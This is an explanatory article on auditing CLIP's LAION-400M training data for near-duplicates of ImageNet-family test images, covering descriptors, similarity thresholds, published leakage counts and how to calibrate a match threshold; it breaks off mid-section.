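# Finding near-duplicates of test images in CLIP's training data

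## CLIP, its training pairs and the images it is tested on

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a model for matching images with text that OpenAI released in 2021. Most earlier image classifiers learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 classes. CLIP instead learned from about 400 million web images and their captions, and it can sort images into classes that weren't fixed before training. Other groups have since used the same method to train models on other data, and these models are also called CLIP.

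Much of CLIP's reputation comes from its accuracy on images that ImageNet-trained models often get wrong. A ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet, gets 77% of ordinary ImageNet test photographs right but only 28% of sketches of the same classes. A CLIP model trained on public web data is less accurate on the photographs (63%) but much more accurate on the sketches (49%). Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) report these figures and question what they mean in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* The sketch test is hard for ImageNet models because ImageNet has hardly any sketches, whereas the web has many and may well include the test images themselves.

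A search of that CLIP model's training data found near-duplicates (the same picture after a crop, a resize or a similar edit) of 1,553 of the 50,889 test sketches (3%), compared with 18 in ImageNet's training set. Even if CLIP got all of those sketches right only because of the copies, they would directly account for about 3 of the 22 points that separate the two models. Drawings that are very close to a test sketch but aren't copies of it raise a harder question.

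### Two encoders and a loss

The unit CLIP learns from is the training pair: one web image with its caption. An image encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a text encoder turns the caption into another list of the same length. Cosine similarity measures how alike two embeddings $a$ and $b$ are:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity runs from -1 to 1, where 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. For the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. It works for any two embeddings in the same space, so an auditor can also compare one image with another.

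Training goes batch by batch. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$. The contrastive loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand term in the brackets treats image $i$ as a multiple-choice question with all $N$ captions as the options, and it is small when the image's own caption gets nearly all the probability. The right-hand term does the same for caption $i$, with the $N$ images as options. Lowering the loss means raising $s_{ii}$, the similarity of each true pair, and lowering the similarity of the mismatched pairs in the denominators. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. CLIP learns it along with its weights, and it typically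 ends near 0.01. Batches are large. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used 33,600 pairs at a time, so each image was compared with 33,599 wrong captions.

CLIP's loss never compares one image with another, so a training image affects how CLIP represents a test image through its caption. Training on a copy of a test sketch captioned "pencil drawing of a retriever" moves the sketch's embedding closer to that of its class name, whereas a copy captioned "IMG_0412" probably teaches the model little about dogs. In an audit, finding a test image in the training data is therefore weaker evidence than finding it with a caption that gives something like its answer.

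CLIP can classify an image given only the names of the classes. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP embeds the prompts and the image. The prediction is the class whose prompt has the highest cosine similarity to the image. Suppose a sketch of a dog scores 0.27 with the dog prompt, 0.24 with "a photo of a cat" and 0.18 with "a photo of a guitar". Dividing by a temperature of 0.01 gives 27, 24 and 18, and taking exponentials and normalising gives probabilities of about 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.01%. The dog prompt wins by only 0.03 in cosine similarity, so a few training pairs could change the answer by shifting the similarities a fairly small amount.

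This procedure is usually called zero-shot classification because the model has been given no labelled examples from the benchmark. The term does not imply that the test images are new to the model.

### LAION-400M

OpenAI built CLIP's training set by searching for image-text pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries, with up to 20,000 pairs per query, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). OpenAI has not released the set, so outsiders who want to search CLIP's training data mostly study models trained on a public substitute. Their findings apply to OpenAI's models only by analogy.

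The usual substitute is LAION-400M, a dataset from the open-data group LAION. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (*LAION-400M*, 2021) built it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by taking every image that had alt-text, the description that a page's author attaches to an image. They dropped pairs with text shorter than five characters or images smaller than 5 KB. They then used OpenAI's CLIP to compare each remaining image with its text, and dropped pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.3, a cutoff they chose by looking at examples. This left 413 million pairs.

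LAION removed duplicates using only web addresses and alt-text, so a picture on forty websites can appear forty times, and a test image with one match may have many. The release contains links and captions rather than images, and some links no longer work, so the copy that Mayilvahanan and colleagues downloaded had only 377 million images. An auditor who downloads the set today will search a somewhat different collection from the one a given model was trained on, which makes failing to find a match weaker evidence that the training data had none. However, LAION also published the CLIP embeddings of all the pairs, with indices for fast similarity search, which makes the set unusually easy to examine.

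### The six test sets

Nearly all the work on this question uses the same six sets of test images. All six take their classes from ImageNet, but their images come from different sources, and an image's source largely determines how likely a web crawl is to contain it.

ImageNet-Val, the standard test, has 50,000 photographs gathered together with ImageNet's training images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new photographs collected by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible, down to the photo site (Flickr) and the upload dates. Models still scored 11 to 14 points lower on these than on ImageNet-Val.

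Wang, Ge and colleagues introduced ImageNet-Sketch in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019). They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name, restricted the results to black and white, and cleaned them by hand. Every original image in the set was therefore already on the open web. When fewer than 50 good images remained for a class, they made up the difference with flipped and rotated copies, so some test images are near-duplicates of each other and one training image can match several of them.

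ImageNet-R consists of renditions of objects, such as paintings, cartoons, origami, tattoos and toys. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected 30,000 of them for 200 classes, mainly from Flickr, and added line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so the two sets overlap. They note that ImageNet's annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." A ResNet-50, a smaller relative of the ResNet-101, misclassifies 8% of ordinary photographs of these 200 classes and 64% of the renditions.

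ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because they are hard to classify. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded images from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and removed those that a pair of ResNet-50s classified correctly. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 images, had 8,925 after that filter, and kept 80. The full dataset has 7,500 images. Selecting images that ResNet-50s got wrong partly explains why a ResNet-101 does so badly on ImageNet-A, so CLIP's strengths account for only part of the gap between the two models there.

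ObjectNet is the nearest thing to a control, because its pictures did not exist before the test was made. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, with the rotation, background and viewpoint chosen at random. They also put a one-pixel red border around every image so that anyone could trace a leak into a training set. ObjectNet has 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. Mayilvahanan and colleagues searched LAION-400M and ImageNet for near-duplicates of the 18,574 ObjectNet images they used, and found none.

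The table gives figures from Mayilvahanan and colleagues for the percentage of images that each of three models classifies correctly. The two CLIP models use the same vision transformer architecture, ViT-B/32, but differ in their training pairs.

| Test set | What it changes | ResNet-101, ImageNet | CLIP, OpenAI's data | CLIP, LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Val | nothing (the standard test) | 77.2 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
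| ImageNet-V2 | a fresh sample by the same procedure | 65.6 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | black-and-white sketches | 27.6 | 42.3 | 49.4 |
| ImageNet-R | renditions in many styles | 39.8 | 69.2 | 73.5 |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that fooled ResNet-50s | 4.5 | 31.4 | 21.6 |
| ObjectNet | odd angles, places and backgrounds | 36.6 | 44.1 | 43.9 |

The two CLIP models score almost the same on ImageNet-Val, but one is 7 points better on sketches and the other is 10 points better on ImageNet-A. Something in the training pairs evidently has a large effect on some tests, though the table doesn't show whether it is copies, closely similar images or something broader. CLIP's lead on ObjectNet, where the search found no near-duplicates, suggests that copies are not the only cause.

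### Effective robustness

Accuracy on a shifted test set, one that differs from the standard test, is a poor measure of robustness by itself, because a model that is better overall will score higher there too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares two hypothetical models, one that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points between the tests, while the first model's drops by only 5.

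Their remedy is to ask what score one should have expected. Across 78 ordinary ImageNet-trained models, accuracy on the standard test predicts accuracy on a shifted test very well, along a line they call $\beta$. The effective robustness $\rho$ of a model $f$ is its distance above that line:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

For ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues found that a model's new accuracy is roughly 1.11 times its old accuracy, minus 20.2 points. If the two imaginary models had taken that test, the line would predict 68.6% for the 80% model and 79.7% for the 90% model, so their effective robustness would be +6.4 and -3.7 points. The CLIP model trained on LAION-400M scores 62.9% on ImageNet-Val, so the line predicts 49.7% on ImageNet-V2. The model actually scores 55.1%, about 5.5 points above the line. This gap is approximate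 because Taori and colleagues fit their own line after rescaling both axes. Among the more accurate models they tested, before CLIP existed, the main outliers were only 1 to 2 points above the line, and those had been trained on far more data than ImageNet.

Effective robustness corrects only for a model's general skill. If a model's training set contains the shifted test images, its accuracy on them rises while its standard accuracy stays the same, so its effective robustness is large and positive. A model that had learned to recognise dogs in any style would get the same result. The ImageNet-trained models used to fit the line saw almost no drawings in training, so the comparison on sketches puts them at a disadvantage.

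### Four relations between a training image and a test image

Whether a high score reflects copying depends on what counts as a copy. We can compare a test image from ImageNet-Sketch, a pencil sketch of a golden retriever sitting in profile, with four images that might be in the training data.

One kind of duplicate is an exact copy, the same file hosted at some web address. Once the auditor has downloaded the images, they can find it with a checksum, a short number computed from the file's bytes.

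A near-duplicate of a test sketch might be a copy from someone's blog, with the margins trimmed and the file saved again at lower quality. A person would recognize the same drawing, but the file's bytes have changed, so comparing checksums would miss it. Finding it requires a measure of visual similarity and a threshold. Mayilvahanan and colleagues count two images as a match when they lie within 0.05 of each other in CLIP's embedding space. A stricter threshold would miss more heavily edited copies, while a looser one would start to match different drawings.

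Training on a different artist's drawing of a different retriever in much the same pose can help a model a lot, even though neither drawing is a copy. No fixed threshold suits such cases, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues use a relative one. They call a training image highly similar if it is closer to some test image than any image in ImageNet's training set is. A drawing with a cosine similarity of 0.80 to our sketch would count if the sketch's closest ImageNet image were at 0.60, but not if it were at 0.85. The definition also covers most exact copies and near-duplicates. It is more useful for an experiment than for counting duplicates, because removing every such image leaves a training set no closer to the test images than ImageNet's is, and researchers can then retrain CLIP and measure how much accuracy it loses. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this, CLIP kept most of its accuracy.

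The last image is a pencil sketch of a teapot. It shares the test image's style but none of its content, and its similarity to the retriever sketch may well be lower than that of an ordinary photograph of a retriever. A similarity search will miss it, as will any pruning based on that search. But thousands of pencil sketches of teapots, cats and chairs could teach a model how pencil lines represent solid things, and photographs could teach it what retrievers look like. Mayilvahanan and colleagues left open whether CLIP combines the two in this way. Testing this means removing a whole style from the training data, which requires a classifier for that style. They doubted that anyone could draw the boundary fairly, because it is unclear whether a tattoo counts as a sketch, or a small drawing on a mug in a photograph. A later study tried to remove renditions as a whole.

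Auditing a CLIP score involves three tasks. The first is to measure the overlap between the test images and the training data, which requires choosing a way to compare images, setting a threshold and searching hundreds of millions of pairs. The second is to find out whether the overlap raised the score, most directly by retraining CLIP without the matching pairs. The third is to trace individual predictions, such as the label CLIP gives a particular sketch, to the training pairs that seem responsible, and to check whether they are.

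## Choosing a descriptor and a threshold for a match

To find copies of test images, an auditor has to choose a descriptor, which turns each image into something a computer can compare, and a threshold, the score above which two images count as the same picture. These choices can greatly change the number of matches found. At what looks like the same threshold, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates in LAION-400M for 70 of the 50,000 ImageNet-Val images, while Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, flagged 2,281.

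Precision and recall describe how well a descriptor works at a given threshold:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{real copies flagged}}{\text{all pairs flagged}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{real copies flagged}}{\text{all real copies}}$$

A higher threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. Someone cleaning a training set can accept fairly poor precision, because removing some harmless images out of hundreds of millions barely changes the set, whereas a missed copy stays in it. Someone who wants to report how many test images leaked, or to compare accuracy on matched and unmatched images, needs most of the flagged images to be real copies.

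### What each descriptor ignores

Most copies on the web differ slightly from the original, so a useful descriptor must ignore some differences between images and respond to others. Its design or training mostly determines which differences it ignores.

A perceptual hash requires no training. The best known, pHash, shrinks an image to a small grey square, splits it into patterns of light and dark that run from coarse to fine, and keeps 64 of the coarsest. Each pattern becomes a 1 if it is stronger than the median and a 0 if it is weaker. The distance between two images is the number of bits that differ. Resizing or recompressing a picture hardly affects its coarse patterns, so only a few bits change. Rotating, mirroring or heavily cropping it moves everything in the frame, so the hashes may differ as much as those of unrelated pictures. A hash takes up only eight bytes, which makes it suitable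 for a fast first pass. Ramos and colleagues report that the developers of OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, used pHash to compare LAION-400M with standard test sets and estimated overlaps of 1% to 5%. That comparison probably missed many cropped copies.

Copy-detection descriptors come from networks trained to match images with their edited copies. Training brings the embeddings of an image and an edited version of it closer together, and pushes the embeddings of other images away. As a result, the embedding changes little when an edit alters the framing, compression or colour. Another photograph of the same dog counts as a non-match, so the embedding must also capture the details that distinguish the two photographs.

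One widely used descriptor of this kind is SSCD (self-supervised copy detection), which Pizzi and colleagues introduced in 2022. According to *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025), SSCD's training also spreads the embeddings evenly through the space, which makes distances more comparable across different kinds of images. That makes it easier to use a single threshold. Another detector, by Shuhei Yokoo, won Facebook AI's Image Similarity Challenge, in which contestants had to match heavily edited pictures to their originals in a large collection. Many of the edited pictures had no original there.

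CLIP learns from captions, so it tends to ignore whatever captions leave out. Photographs of two different footballs, both captioned "soccer ball", should therefore have similar embeddings. This helps with classification, but it can produce false matches in a search for copies.

DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta, learns from images without captions. One network receives a crop of an image and learns to predict a second network's output for a different crop of the same image. Meta designed it for general recognition rather than for finding copies, and it also tends to place different pictures of the same kind of thing near each other.

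### Why OpenAI built its own detector

OpenAI first looked for duplicates with CLIP's own embeddings. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports in an appendix that this produced many false positives and many false negatives. Images of distinct objects that people would describe in the same way, such as soccer balls or flowers of one species, had almost perfect similarity. Copies of a picture with fine textures, such as fur or stripes, could have surprisingly low similarity if they had been shrunk with different resizing methods.

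The false negatives matter to anyone who reuses published embeddings. One resizing method keeps single pixels and another averages their neighbours, so a zebra's stripes can come out differently even when the original files are identical. An auditor should therefore prepare the test images exactly as the training images were prepared. Ramos and colleagues had a related problem when the embeddings that LAION published with LAION-400M didn't fully match the ones they got from OpenAI's code, so they rescaled their test images the way a LAION-related search tool does.

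OpenAI trained a separate detector to fix this. A program made edited versions of images by combining random crops and zooms, aspect ratio changes, shrinking and enlarging, small rotations, JPEG compression and colour shifts. It also chose resizing methods at random, which directly addressed the texture problem. The detector's loss has the same form as CLIP's, but pairs each image with an edited version instead of a caption.

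OpenAI trained a ResNet-50 on about 30 million images from CLIP's training data, with the temperature fixed at 0.07 rather than learned. Each batch had 1,712 images, so the network had to pick out the edited version of each image from 1,712 candidates.

OpenAI replaced the batch normalisation in a standard ResNet-50 with a method that doesn't mix information between images. Batch normalisation rescales each image's activations with averages taken over the whole batch. Those averages contain information about the other images, including the copy, so a network could partly solve the task by using that information instead of comparing the pictures.

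By the end of training, the detector picked the right image nearly 100% of the time. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the detector's recall on the web, where people make edits that the program never produced, or its precision when each test image has hundreds of millions of wrong candidates instead of 1,711. With this detector, OpenAI found overlaps of up to 21.5% between CLIP's training data and its test sets, according to Ramos and colleagues. The test sets with no detected overlap were synthetic or were created after OpenAI had collected the training data.

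### Two tests with different winners

*DATACOMP* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence against using CLIP as a copy detector. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues wanted to remove copies of test images from the 12.8 billion image-text pairs they collected from Common Crawl, so they compared Yokoo's detector with CLIP ViT-B/32 on the Image Similarity Challenge. Yokoo's detector had a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8 at a threshold of 0.604. CLIP needed a threshold of 0.96 to reach the same precision, and its recall there was only 0.02. At these thresholds, Yokoo's detector would find 800 of 1,000 edited copies and raise about 89 false alarms, while CLIP would find 20 and raise about two.

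The challenge's edits are harsher than most edits to images on the web, so Gadre and colleagues ran a second test with milder ones: JPEG compression, flips, rotations, changes of aspect ratio and conversion to greyscale. They sampled about 140,000 images from their test sets and mixed them with 560,000 unrelated images from LAION-2B, a larger relative of LAION-400M. Yokoo's detector did better than a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, on every edit except a very aggressive change of aspect ratio. At high recall, filtering with CLIP would have removed more than twice as much data as filtering with Yokoo's detector.

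Ramos and colleagues nevertheless chose CLIP after running their own test. They took 5,000 random photographs from Flickr30k, which has 31,783 captioned photographs, edited them, and looked up each edited photograph's nearest neighbour in the full set. The edits included flips, rotations, crops of 20 to 100 pixels from every side, blur, noise, shrinking, and various colour changes. They compared CLIP ViT-B/32 with DINOv2 and with a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. All three found every unedited photograph. CLIP did well on crops, horizontal flips, noise and resizing. DINOv2 handled colour changes best but did worse on crops, flips and rotations, which Ramos and colleagues regard as the most common changes when images are duplicated across datasets.

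The two results are compatible because the Flickr30k test only required the original to be nearer to the edited photograph than the other 31,782 photographs were. If the original scores 0.82 and the next most similar photograph scores 0.75, the original passes that test, but a threshold of 0.95 would miss it. When Ramos and colleagues applied thresholds to their own data, CLIP's recall fell much as it had for Gadre and colleagues. At a threshold of 0.98, CLIP found every unedited photograph but only 8% of the edited ones, and at 0.95 it found 16% of the edited ones.

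Every query in the Flickr30k test also had an original to find. In a real audit, most test images probably have no copy in the training data, and the hard part is deciding whether the nearest neighbour is a copy or just the most similar picture. A ranking test doesn't measure how well a descriptor does this. Ramos and colleagues didn't include a copy detector, so their test supports choosing CLIP over DINOv2 and an ImageNet classifier, but not over a copy detector.

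They also chose CLIP because they could use LAION's published embeddings, whereas running SSCD or Yokoo's detector on the whole set requires downloading and processing some 400 million images.

Combining CLIP embeddings with a copy detector may give most of the benefit of both. An auditor can use the published CLIP embeddings to find, say, the 100 nearest training images for each test image, download only those, and run a copy detector on them. For ImageNet-Val this means at most 5 million downloads. The auditor then uses CLIP only to rank images, for which it is fairly good, and doesn't need a CLIP threshold for a match. The shortlist will still miss some copies, particularly of finely textured images whose test and training copies were resized differently.

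### Why a threshold doesn't carry over

Gadre and colleagues report thresholds of 0.604 for Yokoo's detector and 0.96 for CLIP, which give the same precision on the same test. The thresholds differ because the distribution of an encoder's cosine similarities depends on its training. Swapping them would make Yokoo's detector miss many real copies and make CLIP match pictures that merely have a similar subject.

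Two encoders can rank all pairs identically and still need different thresholds. Suppose encoder B's similarity is always half of encoder A's plus 0.5. Their scores have a correlation of 1, but a pair that scores 0.90 with A scores 0.95 with B, so a threshold of 0.95 counts some pairs as matches with B but not with A.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues did most of their work with the CLIP encoder ViT-B/16+ and checked it against the much larger ViT-L/14. They used both encoders to compute each test image's similarity to its nearest ImageNet training image, then correlated the results. The correlations were 0.93 for ImageNet-Val and ImageNet-V2, 0.90 for ImageNet-R, 0.87 for ImageNet-Sketch, 0.86 for ImageNet-A and 0.80 for ObjectNet. The overall distributions of similarity also looked much alike. This is reassuring about their definition of highly similar images, which compares two similarities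 from the same encoder, so that a shift in scale affects both. It is weaker evidence for a fixed copy threshold, because a correlation over all test images mostly reflects the many that have no copy. Two encoders could give similar results for those images but different results for the few hundred most similar pairs. Both encoders are also CLIP models, so they may share the errors that OpenAI described.

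The size of the collection also matters, because a false-positive rate that is negligible among thirty thousand images can be a serious problem in a collection thousands of times larger. At a threshold of 0.95, Ramos and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of at most 2.08 × 10⁻⁷, or about 33 of the 159 million mismatched pairs in their Flickr30k test. At the same rate, each test image would have about 85 false matches among the 407 million images in their copy of LAION-400M. The true rate there must be far lower, since more than 95% of ImageNet-Val images had no match. Flickr30k consists largely of photographs of people in everyday scenes, which probably resemble each other more than they resemble a random web image.

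### How many near-duplicates the searches found

Mayilvahanan and colleagues searched both LAION-400M and ImageNet's training set for near-duplicates of all six test sets, using their distance threshold of 0.05.

| Test set | Test images | With a match in ImageNet's training set | With a match in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Val | 50,000 | 1,336 (2.7%) | 70 (0.1%) |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 10 (0.1%) | 24 (0.2%) |
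| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 (0.04%) | 1,553 (3.1%) |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 (0.3%) | 297 (1.0%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 10 (0.1%) | 5 (0.1%) |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 0 | 0 |

By these counts, ImageNet's own training set contains near-duplicates of 19 times as many ImageNet-Val images as LAION-400M does. For sketches and renditions, LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of more test images, so copies could favour the ImageNet-trained model on ImageNet-Val and CLIP on sketches and renditions.

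Other test sets may have leaked more. Ramos and colleagues found matches in LAION-400M for 10.7% of the test images in OpenImages, a large labelled collection from Flickr. The figures were 9.6% for TextCaps (whose images come from OpenImages), 4.6% for COCO (an object-detection set), and 1.8% for Flickr30k.

The two groups' counts for ImageNet-Val, 70 and 2,281, differ by a factor of more than 30. Yet both groups used the same threshold, 0.95, if "distance" in Mayilvahanan and colleagues' rule means one minus cosine similarity. The larger count appears to include 271 images that score at least 0.98. This comparison and the explanations that follow are inferences from the published figures, not findings of either group.

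The distance might be of another kind. For embeddings of length 1, the straight-line distance $d$ and the cosine similarity are related by

$$d^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$$

so a distance below 0.05 would mean a cosine similarity above 0.99875, which is a far stricter rule. But then one would expect few matches in ImageNet's training set too, and there the two groups nearly agree. Mayilvahanan and colleagues matched 1,336 ImageNet-Val images to it, while Ramos and colleagues matched 1,680 at 0.95 and 789 at 0.98. A count of 1,336 fits a cosine threshold somewhere between those two much better than one of 0.99875.

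Differences between the downloaded copies of LAION-400M can't explain much either. One group had 377 million images and the other had 407 million, 8% more.

One study used ViT-B/16+ and the other ViT-B/32. Their close agreement on ImageNet's training set makes it unlikely that the encoder alone explains their different results on LAION-400M, but it may have contributed. LAION-400M is about 300 times as large as ImageNet's training set, and the number of false matches grows with the size of the collection. If ViT-B/32 produces false matches slightly more often at a threshold of 0.95, it might add a few hundred in ImageNet and far more in LAION. Ramos and colleagues say that their near-identical matches often show the same person or object in different poses, so some of the 2,281 are certainly not edited versions of the same picture.

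A lenient threshold probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though. Even at 0.98, where Ramos and colleagues saw no false positives in their Flickr30k test, they matched 271 ImageNet-Val images to LAION-400M, nearly four times as many as Mayilvahanan and colleagues found at a looser nominal threshold. This suggests that 70 is an undercount, possibly because the fast indices used for such searches can miss neighbours. The best guess is that the true number lies between 70 and 2,281, and checking 100 random pairs from the 2,281 would narrow the range considerably.

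### Matching the text as well as the image

An image match doesn't show that a model was trained on the correct label. Ramos and colleagues matched 789 ImageNet-Val images to ImageNet's training set at 0.98 or above, and 778 of them have a different label there. A model that memorised those training images with their labels would have learned answers that count as wrong on the test.

The problem is worse for models that answer questions about images, because many datasets reuse the same photographs with new questions. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, argues that removing every image match would throw away legitimate training material. Text alone misleads in the opposite direction, since a question such as "What is the title of this chart?" goes with thousands of unrelated charts. DatologyAI therefore removes a training example $x_t$ only if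 both its image and its text match some test example $x_e$:

$$\mathrm{sim}_{\text{img}}(x_t,x_e) \ge 0.95 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|\mathcal{N}(x_e)\cap\mathcal{N}(x_t)|}{|\mathcal{N}(x_e)|} \ge 0.8$$

Image similarity is the cosine similarity of DINOv2 embeddings. $\mathcal{N}(x)$ is the set of all four-word sequences in the question and answer joined together, or three-word sequences if the test text has fewer than ten words. The fraction is the share of the test example's word sequences that also occur in the training example.

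Suppose a test example is "what is the title of this chart sales by region 2019", which has eleven words and so eight four-word sequences. A training example with the same question but the answer "rainfall in peru" shares only the four sequences that lie wholly within the question, so the score is 4/8, or 0.5, and the example stays. If the rule compared only the questions, the score would be 1. The denominator counts only the test text because training examples often contain a test question and its answer inside a long worked solution, and dividing by the length of the solution would make the score too low to detect the match.

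DatologyAI finds every training example whose image passes the threshold, then compares its text with the text of all the test examples, not just the one with the nearest image. Several test questions may share a picture, so the nearest match may be the wrong question. The procedure removed 0.19% of the training examples when applied to 62 test sets.

This rule doesn't transfer directly to CLIP. An ImageNet test image has a class name instead of a question, and a name like "golden retriever" is too short to contain a three-word sequence. For test sets with no usable text, DatologyAI uses only the image and raises the threshold to at least 0.995. For CLIP it seems better to keep all the image matches and record whether each caption names the class, so that the auditor can measure accuracy separately for test images with and without an informative match.

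### What recent audits use

| Audit | Descriptor | Rule for a match | What happened to the matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | Yokoo's copy detector | similarity above 0.604 | removed, about 2.8% of downloaded images |
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/16+ | distance below 0.05 | counted for each test set |
| Ramos and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.98 for identical, 0.95 for near-identical | counted, then used to compare accuracy |
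| Wiedmann and colleagues | SSCD | similarity of at least 0.95 | flagged but left in the released data |
| DatologyAI | DINOv2 plus word sequences | 0.95 for the image and 0.8 for the text | removed, 0.19% of training examples |

Researchers use a threshold of 0.95 with several different encoders, but nothing suggests that it is equally strict for any two of them. It may be popular partly because it is a round number close to 1.

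Wiedmann and colleagues built FineVision, a collection of 24 million training examples for models that answer questions about images, and used SSCD to compare its images with those of 66 public test sets. They tuned the threshold by hand to 0.95 and show examples of errors on both sides of it. The detector flagged charts that shared a template but had different numbers, because they scored just above the threshold, and it missed copies of hand drawings that scored just below. They decided that a flag was not definitive evidence of contamination and released the collection with the flagged images included.

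The missed drawings are a concern for audits of CLIP because ImageNet-Sketch, the test set where copies are most common, consists entirely of drawings. A threshold tuned on photographs may miss many of those copies.

### Calibrating a threshold by hand

No published threshold is safe to borrow, so an auditor has to find one for each test set by looking at pairs of images. The first step is to write down what counts as a copy. The definition has to cover frames from the same burst of photographs, which may look identical at a glance but are not edits of the same picture. It also has to cover mirror images. ImageNet-Sketch contains flipped and rotated versions of its own images, so it makes sense to count these as copies there, and to search with flipped and rotated versions of each test image in case the descriptor fails to match them.

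The auditor then finds the nearest training image for every test image, sorts the pairs into bands by similarity, and draws a random sample from each band. Ideally two people label the sampled pairs independently, in random order and without seeing the scores. The table shows invented results for a test set of 50,000 images.

| Similarity of the nearest training image | Test images | Copies in a sample of 100 | Estimated copies |
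|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and above | 400 | 98 | 392 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 300 | 80 | 240 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 600 | 30 | 180 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 1,500 | 4 | 60 |
| below 0.80 | 47,200 | 0 | 0 |

There are an estimated 872 copies in total. A threshold of 0.95 would flag 400 images with 98% precision but only 45% recall. A threshold of 0.90 gives 90% precision and 72% recall, and 0.85 gives 62% precision and 93% recall. Someone comparing accuracy on matched and unmatched images might choose 0.90, while someone cleaning a training set might use 0.85 or lower.

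The recall figures are less certain than they look because of the last row. Finding no copies in a sample of 100 is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3%, and 3% of 47,200 is 1,416 images. If there were that many, the recall at 0.90 would be 28% instead of 72%. Reducing the possible number of missed copies to about 47 would take much more labelling, with no copies found in 3,000 pairs from the bottom band.

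A second descriptor can reduce the amount of labelling. If the first search used CLIP, the auditor can run a copy detector over shortlisted neighbours in the bottom band and label only the pairs it scores highest. Copies that CLIP scores too low, such as finely textured images, have a good chance of being among those pairs. This works less well if both descriptors tend to miss the same copies, so it is better to pair CLIP with SSCD than with another CLIP model.

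Auditors can also estimate recall by planting copies. They edit some test images in ways that are common on the web, by recompressing them, trimming their margins or turning them grey, and measure how many still score above the threshold when compared with their originals. Gadre and colleagues and Ramos and colleagues both did something similar. The estimate covers only the edits that the auditor thought of, but measuring recall separately for each edit can show that a descriptor catches nearly all recompressed copies and almost no rotated ones. Planting unedited copies can expose faults in the software, which should flag all of them. When Gadre and colleagues passed ImageNet's training set through their whole pipeline as a test, it flagged 100% of the images.

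A published count should include the precision, the number of pairs it is based on, and a range for the recall. It should also state the exact encoder, the resizing method, the size of the collection, and whether the count refers to test images or to pairs. The similarity formula should be included because "a distance below 0.05" could mean a cosine similarity above 0.95 or above 0.99875.

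## Searching hundreds of millions of training images

After choosing a descriptor, an auditor computes cosine similarities between test images and training images. Comparing ImageNet-Val with LAION-400M involves about 20 trillion pairs. That is less work than it sounds, and in the published audits the computation seems to have caused less trouble than poor indices, mismatched embeddings and missing images.

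### Nearest training image or nearest test image

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the training images and $\mathcal{T}$ the test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues define one nearest-neighbour similarity for each test image $t$ and another for each training image $x$:

$$s_{\text{test}}(t) = \max_{x \in \mathcal{D}} s(t,x) \qquad\qquad s_{\text{train}}(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{T}} s(t,x)$$

Here $s(t,x)$ is the cosine similarity of the two images. The table gives invented similarities for two test sketches and three training images.

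| Training image | Test sketch of a retriever | Test sketch of a teapot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Down the columns, $s_{\text{test}}$ is 0.97 for the retriever and 0.58 for the teapot. Along the rows, $s_{\text{train}}$ is 0.97 for A, 0.96 for B and 0.62 for C.

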